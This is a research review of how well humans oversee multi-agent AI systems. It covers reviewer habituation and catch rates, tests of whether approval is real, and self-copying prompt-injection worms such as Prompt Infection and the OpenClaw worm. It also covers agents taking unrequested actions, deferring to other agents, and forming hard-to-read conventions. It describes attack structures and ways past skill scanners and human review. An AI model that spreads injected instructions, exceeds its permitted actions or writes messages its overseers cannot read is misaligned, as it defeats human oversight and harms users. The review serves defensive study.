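Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed agents' code at least ten times. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In most of the remaining reviews they only commented. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review.

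Approval might have risen because the agents improved, though Yu and colleagues have some evidence against this. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the calendar date made little difference. Submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But they didn't measure code quality directly, and better code would also attract fewer comments, so the pattern is consistent with habituation but doesn't establish it.

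In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

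Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But the sample is large, and the commands were supposed to be easy to spot.

### Why catch rates differ so much

A much smaller experiment had a far more encouraging result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

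Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while the testers saw commands. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is probably closer to the experience of a person who relays messages all day.

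If the checks at the four handoffs in the shop example were independent and each caught 13.6% of bad messages, 56% of bad messages would get past all four. At the 5% rate that Anthropic measured late in a session, 81% would get through, and at Yan's rate, about 3% would.

Even that last figure is too optimistic, because some actions were harder to catch than others. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which sounded helpful though nobody had requested it. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Calculated separately for each action, the chance of getting past four independent checks averages 10%. People seem to judge an action more by whether it is sensible than by whether they requested it. A person relaying messages might therefore stop an outrageous one but pass on the shop coder's unrequested change to the text-cleaning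 function, which looks like ordinary tidying up.

### Testing whether approval is real

A company that claims a person approves its agents' actions should be able to show it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks word such claims so that evidence could disprove them. Under this proposal, a bank's claim that a person approves every significant action is void if its logs show that the person accepts actions reflexively. The remaining problem is how to recognise reflexive acceptance.

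**Rejection rate.** This is the easiest figure to collect and among the hardest to interpret. Let b be the share of messages that are bad, p the share of bad messages the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good messages the reviewer rejects by mistake. The overall rejection rate is then

b·p + (1 − b)·f

A reviewer who rejects 3% of messages may be rejecting exactly the 3% that are bad, or may be choosing at random. A falling rejection rate is a warning sign only if the mix of messages has stayed the same.

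The useful **edit rate** is the share of messages whose meaning the person changed, for instance by adding the login tests to the coder's request. Layout fixes don't count. A sensible change is hard to make without reading the message, so these edits suggest that the person read it. A low rate may just mean that the agents write clear messages.

**Time per approval.** At 240 words a minute, a 200-word message takes 50 seconds to read, so a person who approves it after four seconds hasn't read it. Approval time has to be measured from when the person opens the message. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical delay between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became rarer, but the code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time.

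The most informative test is to plant harmless errors and count how many the reviewer catches, which directly measures p, the chance of catching one. For a relay, the organisation would slip in a message such as the tester's advice to turn off the signature check, and make sure the software discards it if the person sends it on. Staff should know that the programme exists but not when a test is coming. The errors should vary in difficulty, and some should arrive late in the day. They should also be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual.

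When tests are rare, it takes a long time to get a reliable estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 12% to 54%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 might miss up to 14% of similar errors. Testing each person once, as in Anthropic's study, gives a good estimate for a large group but almost no information about an individual.

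Reviewers' reports of how much control they have can't replace a measure of what they approve. Yan also tested a design in which people set rules in advance. Most of them chose to have the assistant ask each time, and they then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions it asked them about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Participants in every condition reported having a lot of control. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules condition, so the comparison isn't fully random.

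When the tests turn up a problem, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of consecutive approvals.

### What a person can add

Researchers can also plant errors to test whether a person improves on an automated check. Anthropic's check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in its study, and human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. On this evidence, a person adds almost nothing to software at spotting dangerous commands. Defenders of human relays can reply that people are better at other tasks.

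People often know things that the agents don't. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment performed better when they received contextual information about their cases. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with agents, in which a customer wanted to rebook a trip on the cheapest economy flights. An agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin, while an agent that could consult the customer booked economy. Anthropic also found, in roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, that people who knew the task's subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. Anthropic's testers had none of this knowledge because they were working in an unfamiliar test environment. The shop's owner might know that the login page broke last month and stop a message that any outsider would approve.

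The evidence that people notice absurdity is weaker. Yan's participants were much more likely to stop the public post than the airport call. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was supposed to be obviously dangerous. People may notice absurdity mainly when a message is in plain language and they are still paying attention.

An organisation can also ask a person afterwards why they let something through. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked their participants, they remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. So a person can usually confirm what they decided, but their explanation may leave out what influenced them. Even when the explanation is incomplete, the organisation can usefully hold that person responsible and give them better instructions.

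### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a person relaying their messages, so the evidence on how much a human relay contributes is indirect.

HAS-BENCH comes closest to testing what is lost when people stop relaying messages between agents. It runs the same tasks at different levels of human involvement, from full automation to human-led work, across six areas including airline bookings, coding and bargaining. When a person and an agent worked as equal partners, they completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that the agent had failed alone. Giving the person more control than that brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. In these tests, the person answers questions, gives feedback and authorises actions, but doesn't relay messages between agents. The benchmark also sets the person's behaviour through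 a "persona policy", so the results don't show what a tired employee would contribute.

Yan's experiment keeps the agent's actions identical and varies how people approve them, but it has only one simulated agent and a person in every condition. Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check took the person's place. Users had chosen their own settings, so those who approved manually might have been doing riskier work.

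A proper test would give the same agents the same tasks and planted messages under three conditions: a person reads and relays each message, a person pastes messages without reading them, or the agents communicate directly. Comparing the first two would show what reading adds, and comparing the last two would show how much of the protection comes from delay alone.

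## Experiments on injected instructions passing from agent to agent

Researchers who study injected instructions in teams of agents mostly let the agents communicate directly, so they measure how far an instruction gets when nobody can stop it. Their experiments can't show how many of these instructions a human relay would have caught. But the researchers describe what the agents sent each other, which gives some idea of what a relay would have seen.

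### How an instruction spreads

An instruction injected into a web page, an email or a log normally affects only the agent that reads it. To spread, it must also make that agent repeat it in its output, which the harness delivers to a second agent like any other message. The second agent sees a request from another agent, but not the page, email or log it came from. If it follows the request, it copies the instruction into its own output, which reaches a third agent in the same way. In the online shop, the planted log line reached the coder because the tester happened to repeat it. If the line had also included an instruction to copy it into every report, the coder might have passed it on to the planner.

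*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave the first clear description of how injected instructions spread through a team of agents. The infectious text has four parts. One makes the agent drop its original task, and another gives each agent a job that suits its role and tools. A third is a running note that the agents fill in, so that one agent can read a database and another can send the contents to the attacker. The last part tells each agent to copy the whole text, which lets an attacker reach agents that never read anything from outside the team.

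### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari built small applications in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and other agents, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the result. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack: scams, manipulated content and links to malware. They counted an attack as successful only if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the infectious text. For comparison, they tried a simple injection with instructions for the first agent to pass an order to the second. This injection did not copy itself.

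When all the agents could read the full message history, the copying version did better than the simple one, by 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying version's success fell by about 20%, and the simple version rarely got past the second agent. The exception was stealing data, which needs at least three agents to cooperate. In larger teams with a shared history, the simple version did about 8% better at this, probably because copying the text gave each agent one more task to get wrong.

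GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks overall than GPT-4o, the more capable model. GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring attacks, but when it did follow one, it followed it accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo often did nothing or garbled the injected instructions when copying them.

In a second experiment, 10 to 50 agents lived in a simulated town and chatted in random pairs. One infected agent led to the infection of all the others, after about five turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. Each agent recalled a few memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them, so the infectious text included a request for the top score. That request raised GPT-4o's rating of the text from an average of 1.9 out of 10 to 10. Without it, the infection died out after three turns.

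Lee and Tiwari also tested a label that names the agent behind each message. On its own, it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Claude Code uses similar labels, but its models are much newer. Combining the label with a rule never to modify the user's instructions cut the success rate to 3%, and combining it with special symbols that mark agents' text stopped every attack. But the symbols alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers adapted their method, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. A determined attacker might find a way around the combination too.

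Later work has covered more attack routes. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways to attack a team of agents and tests them all on a system of six agents. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design reduced this to 4.2%.

### Whether agents trust each other more than users

An agent might be more likely to follow an instruction from another agent than the same one from a user or a document. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models to install malware. Seventeen did so when the command came from the user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent sent it.

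The comparison is weaker than it looks, though the last figure is still alarming. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware once in up to 18 attempts, so the figures don't show how often each route worked. Only three models account for the differences. Llama 4 resisted both the user and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. The receiving agent's sole job was to execute whatever other agents sent it, so it may have run the malware for that reason and not because it trusted the sender. Some real systems include an agent like this and would be vulnerable either way. A cleaner test would change only the sender and keep the agent's job, its tools and the wording of the command the same.

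*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) provides further evidence that models defer to each other. It found that they rely too heavily on other agents' opinions, even when these contradict what they know, and make little use of how reliable each agent has been. A person relaying the messages would probably remember, for example, that a testing agent had been wrong twice the day before.

Developers can influence how much agents trust each other. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that raising the level of trust between agents increased a measure of how much they over-exposed information, across 1,488 chains of interactions.

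### A worm on OpenClaw

The 63% success rate in the contagion calculations comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran one of the largest of these experiments. They used a worm to attack OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers to give an agent access to files, commands and messaging apps. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Each time an OpenClaw agent starts, it loads plain text files that set out how it should behave. The worm is designed to make the agent write the attacker's instruction into one of those files, so that the agent treats it as its own standing rule from then on.

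The researchers connected several unmodified copies of OpenClaw through simulated chat channels and infected one of them. The infected copy then tried to infect another by one of three routes: sharing a link to a web page, recommending an add-on (a "skill") from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the instruction directly. The instruction was to collect information about the computer, waste its computing power, or fetch further commands from the attacker. The researchers tested each of the nine combinations of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the instruction, acted on it after a restart, and passed it on during a routine conversation.

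| Route | Success in one step, all five models | Average hops (maximum 5) | Success per hop in the chain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Skill | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

The hop counts come from a separate test with 30 chains per route. It apparently used only MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest to infect. Attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 84% of the time overall, compared with 40% for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, so chains of more resistant agents would probably be shorter. But the test had a limit of five hops, which cut some chains off early. The averages imply that about 24 of the 30 skill chains were still going at that point, compared with about ten of the web chains and hardly any of the direct ones.

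Instructions sent in direct messages weakened because a model had to rewrite them each time they were passed on. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the steps became vaguer. A link or a skill, by contrast, delivers the same file every time.

An agent infected by the worm could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. On average across the five models, first attempts succeeded 46% of the time, and retries raised the overall success rate to 63%.

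An injected instruction's success rate appears to depend on what it tells the agent to do, at least for some models, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that this makes no difference. In their results, the success rate was 69% for collecting information and 57% for fetching further commands. When GLM-5 received the instruction in a direct message, the rates were 62% and 16%.

The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design, in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw using the same model and route. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands before installing them. It blocked the original versions every time but missed versions that the researchers had reworded.

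### What stopped the worm

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on four of the five models. Without any defence, the worm succeeded 65% of the time on these models. They first tried written warnings taken from advice that OpenClaw users share. General advice to be careful reduced the success rate to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is information, not instructions, made little further difference (53%). The strictest version also forbade the agent to change its own files because of a message, a web page or a skill, and the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. Often the agent had both the warning and the planted instruction in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed the one with more concrete steps.

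OpenClaw's built-in controls don't depend on the model's judgement. One restricts which commands an agent can run. The other, a sandbox, confines the agent's actions to a temporary container and discards any changes when the session ends.

| Share of trials in which the agent... | No defence | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| saved the instruction | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| acted on it after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
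| passed it on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the damage but hardly slowed the spread. Zhang and colleagues compare these agents to carriers without symptoms. A company that watched only for harmful actions would see nothing wrong until one of its agents contacted an agent without the restriction.

The sandbox stopped the whole cycle. The researchers ran only a small number of trials, but the result follows from the design, since the worm relies on a lasting change to a file. The sandbox would probably not stop Lee and Tiwari's infectious text, which spreads within a single session and only needs each agent to copy it into its next message.

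Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on. People who publish their configuration may be less careful than others, so this doesn't show how rare the sandbox is in general. The researchers also found a complaint from a user who went back to an older version after spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on OpenClaw's approval requests.

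### False claims that spread by themselves

A false claim can spread without any instruction to copy it. Xie and colleagues gave the first agent in a team an outdated notice that a data source had moved, to imitate a mistake from stale project notes. They then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it in six frameworks:

- In LangChain and MetaGPT, where agents work in a **chain**, the claim advanced one agent at a time.
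- In LangGraph and CrewAI, which have a **star** shape, it jumped to the other agents as soon as the central one had accepted it.
- In AutoGen and CAMEL, where the agents are **fully connected**, it had spread almost everywhere by the third message.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up accepting the claim, including in teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

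So false content can keep spreading without an attacker's help. But the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models normally treat as more authoritative than anything else they read. Agents were much harder to fool when a false claim arrived as an ordinary message, and a bare claim usually got into the final result in less than 12% of runs. The main exception was MetaGPT, at 47% on one set of tasks. When the message presented the same claims as company policy or an urgent security fix, they succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

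Agents apparently question claims to some extent, but an appeal to authority makes them much less likely to. An agent's honest mistakes are rarely labelled as company policy. But if the shop's planner gets something wrong, the coder receives the error as part of its assignment, which may have much the same effect as an appeal to authority.

### More reassuring results

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas can spread between agents through persuasion, but that this is fairly easy to prevent. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They set up a team of six coding agents and gave one of them a text that instilled an ideology and the urge to spread it. Another model had rewritten the text over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

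Harmless ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, spread among most models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The spread also depended on which agents could message each other. When the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the idea usually got no further than that second agent.

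A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, a far better result than Zhang and colleagues got from their warnings. Several differences may explain the gap. Their worm's instructions look like routine set-up steps, while a passion for whales has nothing to do with the job. The worm also gets into the same file as the warning, and the two teams mostly tested different models. A warning is easy enough to add that it is worth including, but relying on it would be risky.

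*Share-Borne AI Virus* includes a test in which the infectious text relied on the agents to copy it, with no outside server to restore it. Most attempts failed at the first hop, but the text spread in 23 of 60 runs, and 12 of those chains ended only because there were no more agents to infect.

### Commercial products

Researchers regularly break commercial agents. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four teams did so in ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. Documented cases of an instruction passing from one commercial agent to another are much harder to find. Antipov's *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026) reports that a malicious request can travel over trusted MCP connections and continue under the name of a trusted assistant.

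The most detailed account comes from a vendor. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack its other models, had found injected instructions that copy themselves. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes three examples:

- An email asked the assistant to answer in Spanish and to quote the whole email in its reply, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so whoever received the reply also received the instruction.
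- A dataset contained a fake system warning. The model deleted the report it was working on and copied the attack into a file.
- A series of Slack messages led the model away from its task step by step, until it forwarded the planted message to other people.

The first two cases used a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the third used GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI's response is to train future models against such instructions. Outside commentators want companies to also limit which agents can write files or send messages.

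Training seems to help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained against GPT-Red, has six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. But that benchmark measures whether an instruction works on one model, and a model can still receive instructions from other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can neither see nor control how an infection reaches it through another organisation's agents.

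### How far the results apply to real systems

The experiments skip or ease the attacker's first step, which is infecting the first agent. Zhang and colleagues infected it themselves, as did Papadopoulos and colleagues. Lupinacci and colleagues arranged the poisoned document so that the agent was likely to retrieve it. If a real attacker infects the first agent one time in ten, a 63% chance of infecting the next agent falls to about 6% overall.

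The test networks are also small and carry few other messages. Most have around six agents, and the largest, Lee and Tiwari's town, has 50. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their worm would spread more slowly in real channels, because these carry a constant stream of other messages and people may notice a suspicious request and step in. But their attack used fixed templates, while a real attacker could adapt the wording to each target.

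Models change quickly, so these results go out of date. Lee and Tiwari tested models from 2024 or earlier, and Lupinacci and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. The five models Zhang and colleagues tested are more recent, but none comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Newer models will probably resist these particular attacks better, but attackers can use newer models too, as GPT-Red shows.

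There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for a public case in which a hidden instruction lay dormant in many agents until a trigger made them all cause damage, and found none up to 5 August 2026. The individual steps have all worked in experiments, and some have happened in real incidents. Matsuoka concludes that the full scenario is technically credible. It is a more elaborate attack than a worm, so the lack of a known case doesn't show that simpler attacks haven't spread.

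### What a human relay would have seen

The table lists what a person relaying the messages in these experiments would have read. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested it on people.

| Message | What the relay would see | Would a careful reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tiwari: one team member to the next | A block of strange instructions in place of a summary | Almost certainly |
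| Lee and Tiwari: the last agent to the user | An ordinary answer with a link | Probably not |
| Lupinacci and colleagues: request to run malware | A long string of encoded characters and a command to run it | Yes, if they know some programming |
| Zhang and colleagues: direct message | A welcome message with set-up steps to save in a file | Perhaps, if they know what the file does |
| Zhang and colleagues: web page or skill | A link, or a recommendation for an add-on | Probably not |
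| Xie and colleagues: outdated notice | A remark that a data source has moved | Only if they know that it hasn't |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues: whale welfare | Questions about whales in the middle of a coding task | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI's email | A reply in Spanish to an email in English, with the original quoted below | The Spanish, yes; the quoted text, probably not |

Some of the injected messages that spread best are among those that look most like ordinary work. Skill recommendations had the highest success rate and the longest chains in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and false claims did far better when they looked like company policy. OpenAI compares well-developed injections to social engineering, and says that detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. People and models may therefore miss many of the same messages, in which case a human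 relay would help least where the agents most need it. The exception is a person who knows something the agents don't, such as where the data source really is.

A person relaying all the messages would also see repetition. An infected OpenClaw agent adds the same set-up steps to replies on unrelated subjects, and tries again when its target refuses. Each new target sees only the messages it receives, but the person might wonder why every new target gets the same advice.

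People who relay messages in their own words may stop an injected instruction from spreading even if they don't notice it. A summary would probably leave out the request to copy the text, much as the models' own rewording gradually weakened the worm's direct messages. Summarizing wouldn't stop instructions that spread through links or skills, because a good summary would include the links and skills.

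If an instruction does get through, later messages may not show where it is stored. In a separate test of 90 infected OpenClaw agents, all 90 still had the instruction in their own files after five restarts. A person relaying messages who became suspicious at that point would have to check those files as well as the messages.

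## Experiments on the conventions agents form among themselves

Messages between agents can become hard to follow even without an attacker. The cause can be a *convention*, which is a word, format or rule that agents come to share without being given it, like "green" in the online shop. Conventions range from easy to nearly impossible for an outsider to read, so it helps to separate four things that people often confuse.

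| What the agents share | Example | Can an outsider read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of choice | Every agent in a group picks the same one of ten equally good names | Yes, but no single message reveals the habit |
| Shorthand built from ordinary words | "Green" for "the quick tests pass" | The words, yes; the meaning, only by knowing how the agents use them |
| Notation designed to be short | "Snarp" for two objects close together | Sometimes; invented words usually need a key |
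| Internal states | Lists of numbers in place of text | No, not without a tool that translates them |

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and calculates with these lists before it picks its next word. Two agents running on compatible models could in principle exchange these internal states directly instead of writing text. A person would then have nothing to read, and would depend on a translation that is hard to check. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, mention a related method that moves a model's own reasoning into "dense tokens", and note that it doesn't produce a language that agents could share. In all the experiments below, the agents exchange text or simple choices, so the results can't show how well people could oversee agents that exchange numbers.

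### The naming game

Long before today's language models existed, researchers were studying how groups settle on a word. One of their main tools is the *naming game*, in which two players meet, each proposes a name for the same thing, and each learns from the result before meeting someone else. The group can settle on a single name even though no one sees the whole group or is responsible for getting it to agree.

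Baronchelli (2026) reviews twenty years of this research in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. In a 2006 model with very simple agents, the switch to a shared word became sharper as the population grew. In 2015, he and Damon Centola paid people to give the same face the same name. One name took over when anyone could meet anyone, but different local names could survive when people met only certain others.

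In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model, play a coordination game. When two agents met, each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the groups agreed on a single letter within 15 rounds. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as small ones.

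The letters were equally good, but some became the convention much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. An agent running Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. That rule favours neither letter, and the agents showed little preference at first, choosing M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting and 48.7% in their second.

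The bias appeared in the third meeting. An agent that had failed twice switched to M 85% of the time if its last partner had chosen M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time if its last partner had chosen Q. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share was 56%. Each additional choice of M made other agents more likely to meet a partner who chose M, so M's lead grew.

Testing one new agent by itself would not have revealed this bias. A person relaying the messages would have missed it too, because they would have seen acceptable letters and a group coming to an agreement. The bias shows up only when somebody compares the outcomes of many groups. It matters little when agents are choosing letters, but it could matter a lot if they were choosing between suppliers or job applicants, which Ashery and colleagues didn't test.

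They did test how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention, by adding agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. They warn that attackers could exploit this through injected instructions. Unlike Lee and Tiwari's infectious text, such an attack wouldn't need a request to copy anything, because the other agents would pick up the new name by trying to match it.

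### Agreement without a reward

Agents may go along with a majority even when they gain nothing by it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers never mentioned agreement. Most of the ten models still tended to join the majority, and a small lead could grow until every agent had made the same choice.

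The researchers call the strength of this pull the majority force. According to *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an earlier version of the study, it depends on the model's abilities and the size of the group, and groups above a certain size no longer agree. Öz gives limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and at least roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the study. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, and these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models can probably agree in even larger ones.

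The agents in this experiment never wrote to each other, so the experiment shows conformity, not a shared language. There was also no right answer, so it can't show how often agents would follow a majority that was wrong. De Marzo describes the result as one basic ingredient of cooperation, but warns that conformity could lead agents that each behave well alone to settle into bad collective behaviour.

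A person relaying messages might unintentionally weaken this effect, because an agent that gets the other agents' messages one at a time doesn't see a tally of all their choices.

Baronchelli reports that in another study, changing the number of agents in a team could strengthen, create or even reverse a bias. A company that tests three agents therefore can't assume that thirty will make the same choices.

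### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs a task that required them to write descriptions rather than just pick a letter. Both partners saw the same ten tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. They swapped roles every turn and went through all ten figures five times. Some pairs were two people, some were a person and GPT-5, and some were two copies of GPT-5.

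| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first pass | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct choices, last pass | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, last pass | 6 | 30 | 56 |
| Descriptions based mainly on an analogy | 68% | 24% | 5% |

People soon settled on short labels such as "the ice skater". The copies of GPT-5 kept writing long geometric descriptions, but they reused so much of their wording that they almost always understood each other. They had formed a convention in plain English. Their descriptions barely got shorter, going from 58 words to 56. Jones and colleagues point out that models have no built-in reason to be concise, while talking takes effort for people.

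Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 did worst. People proposed short labels, but GPT-5 often didn't use them. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, its wording didn't depend noticeably on whether its last description of that figure had worked.

In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies and to keep shortening its descriptions. They became about as short as those people give each other, but mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and very accurate. A short description in ordinary English may therefore work well between two agents and less well for a person.

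The people in the mixed pairs were taking part in the conversation, though. An outsider reading messages between two copies of GPT-5 might understand more or less than those people did, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

Other studies have found that pairs of models form no conventions. Jones and colleagues discuss one by Zeng and colleagues, in which partners described pictures of baskets. When both partners were models, their accuracy fell as the game went on. One partner gave all the descriptions, which may have made it harder for the pair to adapt to each other. Vaduguru and colleagues found that models didn't form conventions until the researchers trained them to be both successful and brief. The trained models formed conventions with human listeners. Whether agents develop a shared way of describing things evidently depends on the model, its training and the task, so results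 from one pair of agents don't reliably predict how another pair will behave.

### Languages built to be short

Agents can write very tersely when researchers ask them to. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had one model describe one of ten pictures and another pick it out. In some games, the first model had to invent a concise language beforehand. GPT-4o's inventions included this one-word message:

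> **snarp**: a matte cylinder (a "zorp") close to a small cube (a "plok")

The invented language saved space. With descriptions of about ten characters, a partner that knew the language picked the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% when GPT-4o used ordinary English. A partner that didn't know about the language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on pictures of geometric objects.

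The researchers also tested 15 people, which is unusual in this field. Each time, participants saw GPT-4o's description of a made-up flag, without a dictionary, and tried to pick that flag out of ten. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

| Reader | Ordinary English, five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of four models, including GPT-4o | 80% | 47% |
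| People | 85% | 43% |

People and models from other companies found the invented language much harder than GPT-4o did. Part of the difficulty comes from having one word instead of five. People still did far better than guessing, perhaps because many invented words are blends of English ones, such as "Twinstar" for a flag with two stars. GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged only about ten entries, so a person given one would probably have done much better, but the researchers didn't test this.

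GPT-4o also coined words when nobody had asked for a new language. When it had to describe a picture in a single word, it made one up between 14% and 64% of the time, depending on the type of picture. When allowed two words, it did so 1% of the time or less. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models can make their messages hard for outsiders to understand when told to.

Pei and colleagues had copies of a model invent notations for solving problems and kept the ones that gave correct answers in the fewest *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. They repeated this over several generations and report that the notations need three to six times fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model Qwen3-8B used 3.4 times fewer tokens on one set of mathematics problems (257 instead of 878), with almost no loss of accuracy. On harder competition problems, it used only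 1.8 times fewer, and accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.7%.

The rules of the notation also add 500 to 2,000 tokens to the model's input, although an operator can store and reuse them. The notations mostly shorten a model's own reasoning, so the saving on messages between the shop's planner and coder could be quite different.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can read much of the notation. To find the average of all three-digit palindromes, for example, the model lists them, counts 90, gives their sum as 49,500 and divides. In another problem, eight people sit at a round table, and three of them refuse to sit next to each other. The model writes the number of seatings as 7! × 4! × 5 and gives the answer as 1,440. The answer is correct, but the multiplication comes to 604,800. A valid calculation would seat the other five people in 4! = 24 ways and then place the three in the gaps in 5 × 4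 × 3 = 60 ways. Because the final answer is correct, only someone who can follow the symbols could see that the written steps don't produce it.

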